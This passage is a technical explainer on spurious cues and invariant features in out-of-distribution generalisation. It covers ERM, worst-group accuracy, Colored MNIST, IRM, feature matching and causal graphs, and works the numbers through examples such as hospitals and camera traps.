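# Invariant features and reliance on spurious cues in out-of-distribution generalisation

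## What a spurious cue is and why it fails on new data

Suppose an image classifier has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs in its training data show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so a rule that ignores the animal and checks for grass or sand gets nearly all of them right. But the same rule labels a photograph of a cow on a beach "camel". The background is a spurious cue, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in some data but its relation to the label changes in other data. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label stays the same wherever the animal is. According to one influential account, models should rely on invariant features alone if they are to work on new kinds of data.

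The story is a thought experiment, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as one. Some later papers, including *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues), retell it as an experiment that Beery, Van Horn and Perona carried out in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). Beery and colleagues instead ran a few photographs, none of them of camels, through a commercial tagging service. It gave "cow" with 0.99 confidence for an animal in a pasture, but for cows by the sea it returned "beach" and "water" and not "cow".

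Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A classifier trained on ten locations in the American Southwest misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine others. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at the original locations and 19.56% at the new ones, which is still more than double. The scenery around the animal therefore cannot account for the whole increase in errors at new locations, where lighting and camera angle also differ.

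### Environments and ordinary training

An environment (or domain) is one source or condition of data collection, such as a camera site or a hospital, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) describes how a diagnostic score developed at one medical centre can do markedly worse at another, because the centres handle specimens differently and their patients differ in diet, surroundings and genes. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents, for which a new UN document is in-distribution and a user's colloquial request is out-of-distribution.

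Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ from all environments and looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. Minimising average loss is hard to improve on for in-distribution problems. Arjovsky notes that, as the amount of data grows, no algorithm generalises better unless one makes assumptions about the distribution. But average loss does not distinguish between a correlation that will last and one that will not. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable cue, but pooling the photographs discards this information.

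ERM can raise a model's accuracy by exploiting a spurious cue, but make the model worse on data where the cue no longer holds. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) illustrates this with photographs of trucks and buses. When the probability that a truck in the training data was white was raised from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on a test set without the colour bias fell by 21%.

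Average accuracy on in-distribution data can hide such a loss almost completely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore divided their data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, usually the one that matches the bird's habitat. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives the test results of ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA (a dataset of celebrity faces) and MultiNLI (where the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither).

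| Dataset | Label | Spurious cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses. Someone must already know the cue to form the groups, and accuracy in the smallest groups is sensitive to labelling errors, which Waterbirds contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) identifies three landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds and traces an anomaly in its own worst-group results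 to them.

Large models trained on much of the web still rely on spurious cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, gathered 124 such cues from questions about real images, such as ski poles held by someone who is walking. All 15 vision-language models in the study scored below random guessing (40.7%) on these questions, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The researchers started with questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly and kept only cues that lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points, so the gap does not measure how often such cues matter in everyday use.

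*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) avoids that kind of selection by rendering scenes in which a simple picture cue is right for exactly half of the statements. For example, a model might judge whether an object fits through a gap by comparing their widths in pixels, which goes wrong if the object is nearer the camera. In randomly arranged scenes, such cues are right 82% to 99% of the time, so a model can score well by relying on them. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort was correct on 96.0% of statements when the cue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. When given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, GPT-5.5 and two other frontier models answered 99% to 100% correctly, so the reasoning itself was probably not too hard.

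Both studies compare answers with and without a misleading cue instead of comparing training data with test data. Web-scale datasets cover so many domains that a supposedly new one may already be among them (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*), so this is probably the better comparison for web-trained models.

### The worst case over all environments

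To say what a model should achieve on new data, one needs a goal that covers environments nobody has sampled. Write $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ for the training environments and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ for the larger set of environments under consideration, including any in which the model might end up. The risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. The usual goal is the lowest worst-case risk:

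$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Worst-group accuracy is a special case. Sagawa and colleagues let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contain every possible mixture of their groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on the groups, so it is never higher than the risk on the worst group. Checking each group is therefore enough to find the highest risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

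A single noisy environment, where every model does badly, can dominate the maximum error across environments and hide real differences between models in the others. One alternative is an average weighted by how likely each environment is. Arjovsky doubts that people can often write such probabilities down, or compute with them if they could, whereas taking the maximum requires only a list of possible environments.

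That list has to be restricted for the goal to be useful. Ahuja and colleagues give the argument for a task with two labels, 0 and 1. Suppose training returns the classifier $f^*$, and that in some environment outside the training set the correct label for every input $x$ is $1 - f^*(x)$. The error rate of $f^*$ there is 100%. The same argument applies to any classifier, so if $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ admits every environment, all classifiers have the same worst case and the goal gives no reason to prefer any of them. More training data do not help, since they come from other environments.

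A larger number of training environments does not help by itself either. If a thousand hospitals all serve identical populations, there is little reason to expect a model trained on their records to succeed on a markedly different population. Dwork and colleagues weaken the goal, requiring the learner only to do about as well in the new environment as the worst candidate that fits all the observed ones. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the environments are related, but it becomes vacuous when the observed environments are uninformative.

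Most other work keeps the strong goal and restricts $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Some researchers assume that the test distribution lies within a certain distance of the training distributions, or that it is a mixture of them. Others assume that it arises from them by a known symmetry, such as a rotation. Invariance instead assumes that the relation between certain features and the label is the same in every environment of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, while everything else may vary. This excludes the environment with reversed labels, because cow-shaped animals cannot have the label "camel" in any environment. It still allows an environment in which every cow stands on sand. The grass rule fails completely there, while a rule based on shape does as well as it does in any other environment.

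A small artificial example in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that how well a classifier generalises depends on what can vary between environments. A classifier that uses an unstable variable errs 1% and 4% of the time in the two training environments, but 49% in a new one. A classifier that uses only the direct causes of the label errs 20% of the time in all three. The second classifier is stable but less accurate in training, so anyone choosing by training error would pick the first. A third, which uses a consequence of the label, errs 3%, 5% and 4% of the time, because the example keeps the mechanism behind that consequence fixed. If that mechanism had changed, the third classifier could have failed too.

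### Colored MNIST

The example that recurs most often in this literature is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They built it in three steps:

1. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 0.25 the preliminary label flips. The result is the final label, which the model must predict.
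3. The digit gets a colour, red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, except that with some probability the colours are the other way round. That probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
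| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Shape is the invariant feature and colour is the spurious one. The colour depends on the final label, after the random flips, and not on the digit. Colour is the better predictor during training. If the two training environments are equally large, a rule that uses colour alone is right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a rule that uses shape alone. In the test environment, the colour rule is right 10% of the time and the shape rule is still right 75% of the time. The worst-case error across the three environments is therefore 90% for colour and 25% for shape.

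A neural network trained with ERM behaved much like the colour rule. Its accuracy was 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% of a coin toss. The same training on grey versions of the images gave 73.5% and 73.0%. The network could evidently learn the shapes, but relying on colour made it fail on new data.

Colored MNIST makes the case for invariant features about as cleanly as one could wish, but its designers chose both the cue and the reversal. Benchmarks assembled from real data offer no such assurance. On many popular ones ERM often has the highest out-of-distribution accuracy of any method, and models that do better in-distribution generally do better out-of-distribution too, which is not what one would expect if spurious cues were doing harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy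 on the Line Misspecified?*, put this down to the benchmarks, which in their view lack the shifts that would make reliance on a cue costly. Anyone who wants to judge a benchmark, or a method by its score on one, therefore has a number of questions to answer:

1. Which features should keep the same relation to the label, and across which environments?
2. Do the invariant features settle the label, as an animal's shape settles whether it is a cow, or does the rest of the input still help, as colour does in Colored MNIST?
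3. Which training objective suits labels of that kind?
4. Does the test data contain feature values that were absent from training, or does it change how familiar values relate to the label?
5. Does a model that relies on the cue actually lose accuracy on the test data?
6. Do other benchmarks favour the same models and methods?
7. Do the training environments differ in ways that would allow any method to find the invariant features?
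8. Should the model discard unstable features at all, or would they be useful where people intend to use it?
9. Is the cue really spurious, and did it cause the failure in question?

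## Stating which features should be invariant

Whether a feature is invariant depends on what can change between environments, and the usual way to write this down is a graph of causes and effects. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause (or parent) to its effect. Behind the graph stands a structural equation model, which sets each variable by a function of its parents and some random noise:

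$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(X_i), N_i)$$

An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues treat every environment as the result of some intervention, so describing $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ means specifying which equations may change and how.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of predicting lung cancer from patient records at different hospitals. Smoking is a cause of the cancer. Infections that appear in chest X-rays are an effect of it, and the graph also treats the marks that technicians put on X-rays as an effect:

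$$\text{hospital} \to \text{smoking} \to \text{cancer} \to \text{infection}$$
$$\text{cancer} \to \text{marks} \leftarrow \text{hospital}$$

The hospital has an arrow to smoking because some populations smoke more than others, and an arrow to the marks because technicians' habits differ. It has no arrow to cancer, which is a strong assumption because it rules out a hospital that diagnoses cancer by a laxer standard or whose patients share some unrecorded exposure.

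Suppose that, at every hospital, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer, and the infection appears in 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without. At hospital A, 50% of patients smoke, compared with 10% at hospital B. Technicians at A mark the X-rays of 70% of patients with cancer and 5% of those without, while technicians at B mark X-rays at random.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
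|---|---|---|
| Cancer among smokers | 20% | 20% |
| Cancer among patients with the infection | 50% | 24% |
| Cancer among smokers with the infection | 67% | 67% |
| Cancer among patients with marked X-rays | 63% | 4% |
| Smokers among all patients | 50% | 10% |
| Smokers among patients with cancer | 91% | 53% |
| Infection among patients with cancer | 80% | 80% |

The pattern follows from the graph alone. The hospital affects cancer only through smoking, so once we know whether a patient smokes, the hospital adds no information about cancer. The marks behave differently because the hospital and cancer both have arrows into them. We still need to know which hospital a marked X-ray came from, since a mark suggests cancer at A but is uninformative at B. A variable with two arrows into it is called a collider, and conditioning on a collider generally makes its causes informative about each other.

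Wald and colleagues classify the infection as non-spurious even when it is used alone. Under their graph, this holds only if cancer is equally common everywhere. In this example, cancer is rarer at B, so the same infection is weaker evidence of cancer there. The infection becomes invariant when the model uses it together with smoking.

### Three conditions that share a name

Papers on this subject call at least three different conditions "invariance". Write $\Phi(X)$ for the features that a model extracts from an input $X$. Each condition requires a different distribution to be the same in every environment $e$:

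- **Invariant prediction:** the label's distribution given the features, $P^e(Y \mid \Phi(X))$. A weaker version requires only the same mean, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)]$.
- **Feature matching:** the features' own distribution, $P^e(\Phi(X))$.
- **Class-conditional matching:** the features' distribution given the label, $P^e(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$.

Only invariant prediction is what defines an invariant feature. In the hospital example, smoking satisfies it and fails both kinds of matching, whereas the infection on its own satisfies only class-conditional matching. Bayes' rule connects the conditions:

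$$P^e(Y \mid \Phi(X)) = \frac{P^e(\Phi(X) \mid Y)\, P^e(Y)}{P^e(\Phi(X))}$$

Class-conditional matching implies invariant prediction only when the labels have the same frequencies everywhere, because every term on the right is then fixed.

#### Invariant prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this condition to look for causes. They rely on the fact that the label's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on variables other than the label. Their method, invariant causal prediction, fits a regression on each subset of the input variables and tests whether the residuals (the label minus its predicted value) have the same distribution in all environments. It keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. Since the true causes form one such subset, with high probability every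 variable it keeps is a cause.

The method does not require knowing what the interventions were. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for instance, the activity of one gene varied more under interventions than without them, but the difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene. This makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first one's activity.

Indirect causes can fail the test. The price of cigarettes affects cancer through smoking, but banning smoking in one region breaks the link between price and cancer there without changing the effect of smoking on cancer. An incomplete set of direct causes can fail too. If the environments differ too little, subsets that should fail can pass. With identical environments and Gaussian data, every subset of features passes, including the empty set and subsets that contain effects of the label. Invariant causal prediction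 then reports no causes, which is cautious but doesn't help someone who needs a predictor.

The method is impractical for images because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million with only 20 variables. Arjovsky adds that a fixed subset of pixels would mean little, because an animal can appear anywhere in a photograph.

#### Feature matching

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced a feature-matching method for domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from the target environment. A feature extractor feeds two classifiers. One predicts the label, and the other predicts which environment the input came from. Training adjusts the extractor to make the label easier to predict and the environment harder to predict. It does the latter by reversing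 the sign of the gradient that flows back from the environment classifier, so the features gradually carry less information about the environment.

The justification is a bound on the target error. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it reads

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \text{distance between the feature distributions} + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the two environments. Training reduces the source error and the distance. The guarantee is useful only if $\beta$ is small, and Ganin and colleagues note that this requires one classifier to do well in both environments.

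Training can itself make such a classifier impossible. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both environments. If the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any classifier is wrong about each value in exactly one of the two environments, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a classifier that is always right on the source is always wrong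 on the target. The term $\beta$ has risen from 0 to 1, but nothing in the training objective measures this change.

Feature matching also does harm when label frequencies change. Suppose half the source labels are 1, compared with 90% of the target labels. A model that is perfect on the source predicts 1 half the time. If the features match, it must also predict 1 half the time on the target, so it gets at least 40% of the target examples wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues use this example and give the highest possible accuracy as 20%, but it is 60%. If only the label frequencies had changed, ordinary training on the source would have produced a classifier that worked on the target.

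*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for any number of classes. If the feature distributions match and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the source and target label distributions. The bound is loose, giving less than 10% in the case above, but it holds for any algorithm and any amount of data.

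#### Class-conditional matching

One response is to compare features only within each class. Arjovsky and colleagues credit a method of this kind to Li, Tian and colleagues (2018). Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the condition that features match within each class "generalized label shift". The older assumption of label shift is that inputs of a given class look the same in both environments, which is false if one environment has synthetic images and the other real ones. The generalised version requires this only of the extracted features. Two collections of handwritten digits, for example, might differ in their pixels but agree in the contours of each digit.

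This condition suits tasks in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. If it holds and a classifier uses these features, its error rate on any given class is the same in both environments. Its overall error is an average of those rates weighted by class frequency, so it cannot exceed the error rate on the worst class, however the frequencies change. The output of a classifier that is always right also satisfies the condition, since that output is the label, but it would violate feature matching whenever label frequencies differ between the environments.

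The condition is misleading when the feature produces a noisy label and the feature's frequencies change across environments. It works in Colored MNIST because the mix of digits and the label frequencies are the same in all three environments. If another environment had digits from 5 to 9 in 90% of its images, instead of about half, shape would still agree with the label 75% of the time for every digit. However, the proportion of images with label 1 that show one of these digits would rise from 75% to 96%. A method that requires class-conditional matching would therefore reject digit shape, even though that is the feature it should keep.

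### A regression with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small regression problem to show how hard it can be to state the right condition. Every variable is Gaussian, and $s$ is a variance that changes between environments:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

So $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect. Suppose someone predicts $Y$ by least squares. With $X_1$ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of $X_1$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_1$, which is $s/s = 1$ in every environment. With both variables, one can think of $X_1$ and $X_2$ as two measurements of $Y$, with error variances $s$ and 1. The best combination weights each measurement by the inverse of its error variance:

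$$\hat Y = \frac{X_1/s + X_2}{1/s + 1} = \frac{1}{1+s}\,X_1 + \frac{s}{1+s}\,X_2$$

| Variables used | Coefficient | $s = 1$ | $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | on $X_1$: $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | on $X_2$: $2s/(2s+1)$ | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Both | on $X_1$: $1/(1+s)$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | on $X_2$: $s/(1+s)$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient everywhere, yet $X_1$ fails almost every condition described so far. The regression's residuals have variance $s$, so $X_1$ fails the test in invariant causal prediction. Its own variance is $s$, so it fails feature matching. Given $Y = y$, it has mean $y/2$ and variance $s/2$, so it also fails class-conditional matching. However, the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ does stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only equal means, and their training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), is meant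 to enforce this condition. For a label that is either 0 or 1, equal means imply equal distributions, because the mean determines the whole distribution.

Feature matching can also accept a feature whose relation to the label reverses between environments. In a variant from Arjovsky's thesis, all the noise variances are 1. The mean of $X_1$ is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and $X_2$ is $10Y$ plus noise in the first and $20Y$ plus noise in the second. The feature $X_2 - 30X_1$ is Gaussian with mean −20 and variance 501 in both environments, so it matches, although Arjovsky concludes that only a constant feature could. Its covariance with the label is −10 in the first environment and +10 in the second.

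In the original example, the harm from relying on $X_2$ depends on what else may change. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention on $X_2$, including one that sets it to a million. The rule learned at $s = 4$, which is $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$, would then be wrong by roughly 800,000. Only a rule that ignores $X_2$ has a finite worst-case error under such interventions. If only $s$ can change, however, the mean squared error of the rule learned at $s = 4$ is $0.04s + 0.64$, compared with $s$ for $X_1$ alone, so using $X_2$ is better whenever $s$ is above about 0.67. The changing coefficients show that $X_2$ is not invariant, but whether relying on it is dangerous depends on whether something could alter how $X_2$ arises.

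### Invariant features that are not causes

"Invariant" and "causal" do not mean the same thing, although the example ends with the cause as the only safe feature. If $s$ were fixed and nothing interfered with $X_2$, both coefficients in the joint regression would be constant, and the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ would be invariant even though $X_2$ is an effect. Smoking and the infection form such a pair in the hospital graph. In the artificial example of Jalaldoust and colleagues, a consequence of the label worked as a predictor because of the same kind of stability.

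An effect of the label helps to make an invariant prediction if both the way the label produces it and the label's distribution given the other features in use are the same everywhere. The first condition alone is not enough, because the equation for $X_2$ is identical at $s = 1$ and $s = 4$, but the inference from $X_2$ back to $Y$ changes.

Arjovsky's thesis states that the predictor based on the direct causes is the only invariant one if $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every intervention on variables other than the label. If $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is smaller, other predictors may also be invariant, and some of them may be more accurate. A cause also need not be invariant. If hospitals differ in how they diagnose cancer, the graph needs an arrow from hospital to cancer, and smoking does not predict the diagnosis in the same way at every hospital.

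*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) distinguishes domain-invariant from domain-general representations. A representation is domain-invariant if the label's distribution given that representation is the same across the observed environments. It is domain-general, for a particular graph, if that distribution is the same across every environment the graph can generate. Calling a feature domain-general is therefore a claim about a graph, and someone who doubts the graph can reject the claim without disputing any of the data.

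The gap between the two matters most when a model uses only some of the causes. Suppose asbestos also causes lung cancer and exposure is equally common at two training hospitals. Smoking alone may then look invariant. At a third hospital, near a shipyard, more patients have been exposed, so cancer is more common among both smokers and non-smokers. A model that uses only smoking underestimates their risk. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that a strict subset of the causes can pass a test of invariance on the observed environments without being domain-general.

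In Salaudeen and Koyejo's graph, the environment acts on every effect of the label, so only the causes are domain-general. Under the graph of Wald and colleagues, the combination of smoking and infection is also domain-general. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that their method has trouble in such cases. It learns one representation meant for the causes and another meant for the effects, and it may swap them if the effects alone also give an invariant prediction. One warning sign is that the separate classifiers it trains for each environment are interchangeable.

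### Graphs for images

Photographs, unlike patient records, don't come with named variables, and a causal graph between pixels would make little sense, so the usual solution is to put hidden variables in the graph. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that core factors, such as the animal's shape, and non-core factors, such as background and pose, together produce the image, and that the core factors alone produce the label. Both processes are the same in every environment, but how often each combination of core and non-core factors occurs varies. Other authors call the two kinds of factor content and style, semantic and variation factors, or stable and non-stable features, so papers that seem to disagree may be using the same graph.

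Under this graph, a model that responds only to the core factors and has the lowest possible training loss is also optimal in a new environment if every value of the core factors there also occurred in training. This condition is a form of support overlap that applies only to the core factors. It holds for a cow on a beach, but not for a breed of cow whose shape never appeared in the training photographs.

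The graph does not fit every image benchmark. In Colored MNIST the colour depends on the final label, which requires an arrow from label to colour that Zhang and colleagues' graph lacks. Even the direction of the arrow between image and label is open to dispute. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students. One cites Bernhard Schölkopf's view that the label of a handwritten digit causes the image, because the writer had a digit in mind before making any marks. The other replies that the labels in most datasets are annotations by people who looked at the images, so the image causes the label.

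Which invariance condition is appropriate depends on how the dataset got its labels, so two benchmarks with identical images could need different causal graphs. If radiologists labelled a set of chest X-rays from the images, the label is a consequence of the image, and invariant prediction is the natural condition provided that they all read images in the same way. If the labels come from biopsies, the disease produced both the label and the signs in the image. A change in how common the disease is will then change what those signs predict, even though the disease looks the same on X-rays as before.

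## Deciding whether invariant features settle the label

A model that uses only invariant features gives up whatever the rest of the input could have told it about the label. That may be a great deal or nothing at all, depending on how the labels arose. Ahuja and colleagues divide tasks into two classes on this basis. Write $\Phi^*(X)$ for the invariant features of an input $X$:

- **Fully informative invariant features:** $Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)$ in every environment $e$ of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Once one knows the invariant features, nothing else in the input helps to predict the label.
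- **Partially informative invariant features:** $Y^e \not\perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)$ in at least one environment. There, the rest of the input still helps.

Full informativeness does not make the label certain. In Ahuja and colleagues' model of this class, a fixed rule $g$ computes a label of 0 or 1 from the invariant features, and random noise then flips it with some probability $q$ below one half:

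$$Y^e \leftarrow g(\Phi^*(X^e)) \oplus N^e, \qquad N^e \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the label flips when $N^e = 1$. The noise is independent of everything in the input, so no other feature can reveal which labels flipped. With $q = 0.25$, even the best predictor is wrong a quarter of the time, but the invariant features are still fully informative. If $q = 0$, the label is deterministic, so the invariant features must be fully informative.

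The class also depends on which invariant features one considers. In the hospital example, 20% of smokers have cancer, but the rate is 67% among those with the infection and 5% among those without it. Smoking alone is therefore only partially informative. Smoking and infection together would be fully informative if the records contained nothing else, even though a third of smokers with the infection do not have cancer.

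But the records also contain the technicians' marks. At hospital A, a smoker with the infection has a 67% chance of cancer if we ignore the marks, 97% if there is a mark, and 39% if there isn't. At hospital B, where the marks are random, the chance is 67% either way. One hospital like A is enough to put the task in the partially informative class, so seeing only hospitals like B, however many, can't prove full informativeness, because the next one may be like A.

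### Colored MNIST under different colouring rules

In the original Colored MNIST, shape is only partially informative. Take a digit from 5 to 9, whose shape suggests label 1, in the training environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{shape 1, colour 1}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1} \approx 0.96$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{shape 1, colour 0}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.1}{0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

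Shape alone gives 0.75, so colour adds a lot. In the test environment, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, shape alone gives the higher figure.

Because colour depends on the final label, it carries information about which labels were flipped. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, built a version without this property. Its labels are the digit classes, with no flips. They drew a random colour for each image and kept the coloured image with probability 0.9 if colour and label matched and 0.1 if they did not. The other environments use different probabilities. Colour agrees with the label as often as in the original, but shape alone determines the label. Even if a quarter of these labels were flipped after the colouring, the chance of label 1 given shape 1 would be 0.75 whatever the colour.

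In another version from the same paper, colour indicates whether the noise has flipped the label. The table compares all four rules in the environment with the 0.9 setting.

| What the colour follows | Label 1, given shape 1 and colour 1 | Label 1, given shape 1 and colour 0 | Shape is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final label, after flips (original) | 96% | 25% | partially informative |
| The digit, with no flips | 100% | 100% | fully informative |
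| The digit, with flips added afterwards | 75% | 75% | fully informative |
| The flip itself | 25% | 96% | partially informative |

The last row shows why a cue's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether the cue adds anything to shape. If the two groups of digits are equally common, both labels are equally likely with either colour, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. Combined with shape, though, it is as useful as in the original. In the second row, colour alone predicts the label 90% of the time but adds nothing to shape.

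### Benchmarks sorted by the source of their labels

Ahuja and colleagues sort the benchmarks in their experiments by what produced the labels. The three linear unit tests in the table are small artificial problems from earlier work.

| Benchmark | Source of the label | Cue | Invariant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | digit class, then random flips | colour set by the final label | partially informative |
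| Colored MNIST, colour tied to the digit | digit class | colour | fully informative |
| Linear unit test 1 | a number computed from its causes plus noise | effects of that number | partially informative |
| Linear unit test 2 | features of an artificial cow or camel | background that usually matches the animal | fully informative |
| Linear unit test 3 | a coin toss, which then shapes all the features | features whose typical values differ by environment | partially informative |
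| Terra Incognita | people looking at camera-trap pictures | background | fully informative, by assumption |
| COCO on colours | people looking at photographs | coloured backgrounds | fully informative, by assumption |

Equations or a program produced the labels or the cue in the first five entries, so anyone can check their class. The last two entries rest on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the annotators did not need unreliable features such as the background. Ahuja and colleagues think the same holds for most human-labelled datasets. They note that people may use the background when the object in a picture is blurred, but they consider such cases rare.

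Camera traps are likely to produce images in which the animal is hard to identify, because animals move, appear at night and stand half out of the frame. Annotators may use the background to label these images, but they may also use information from outside the image. For example, an annotator might identify a blurred animal from a sharper picture taken a second later. The label is then correct and doesn't depend on the background, but the blurred picture doesn't show enough of the animal to determine the label. Full informativeness requires that the label depend on invariant features present in the model's input, and people who label data often have information that isn't in that input.

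In Terra Incognita, each environment is one camera location, so the scenery within it is nearly constant and cannot help identify an animal. If the animal is blurred, only lighting and seasonal vegetation could add information. For example, if its outline could be a raccoon or a squirrel, darkness makes the raccoon more likely.

Scenery matters when a model is trained on several locations, because scenery identifies the location and the mix of species differs between locations. Suppose dogs and coyotes are equally likely to produce a certain blurred outline, and coyotes make up 90% of these animals at one location and 50% at another. An animal with that outline is then a coyote 90% of the time at the first location and 50% at the second, so the outline is not an invariant feature. For such pictures, the dataset belongs to neither class. The footnote leaves open the empirical question of how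 many such pictures there are.

Training methods' scores do not establish whether invariant features settle the label. Ahuja and colleagues expected IRM to do badly on Terra Incognita because of how they had classified the dataset, but IRM reached 54.6% accuracy against 49.8% for ERM. ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 4.4 points, so this result is weak evidence in either direction.

COCO on colours has a different weakness, because the pixels of some objects may not settle their labels. The annotators labelled ordinary photographs, so they cannot have used the background colours added later, but they may have used the original surroundings to identify an object that was small or half hidden. In training, each object instead appears on its class's own colour with probability 0.8. If an object's pixels fit two classes equally well, and the remaining 20% is spread evenly over nine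 other colours, seeing the colour of one class makes that class 97% likely. The colour therefore adds information about the label that the object's pixels lack, as in the original Colored MNIST, though perhaps for only a few images.

Labelling errors alone do not stop invariant features from being fully informative. For example, Waterbirds counts three landbird species as waterbirds, but a bird's species still determines its label. Errors matter here only if some other part of the input reveals them.

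### Diagnoses from records and later outcomes

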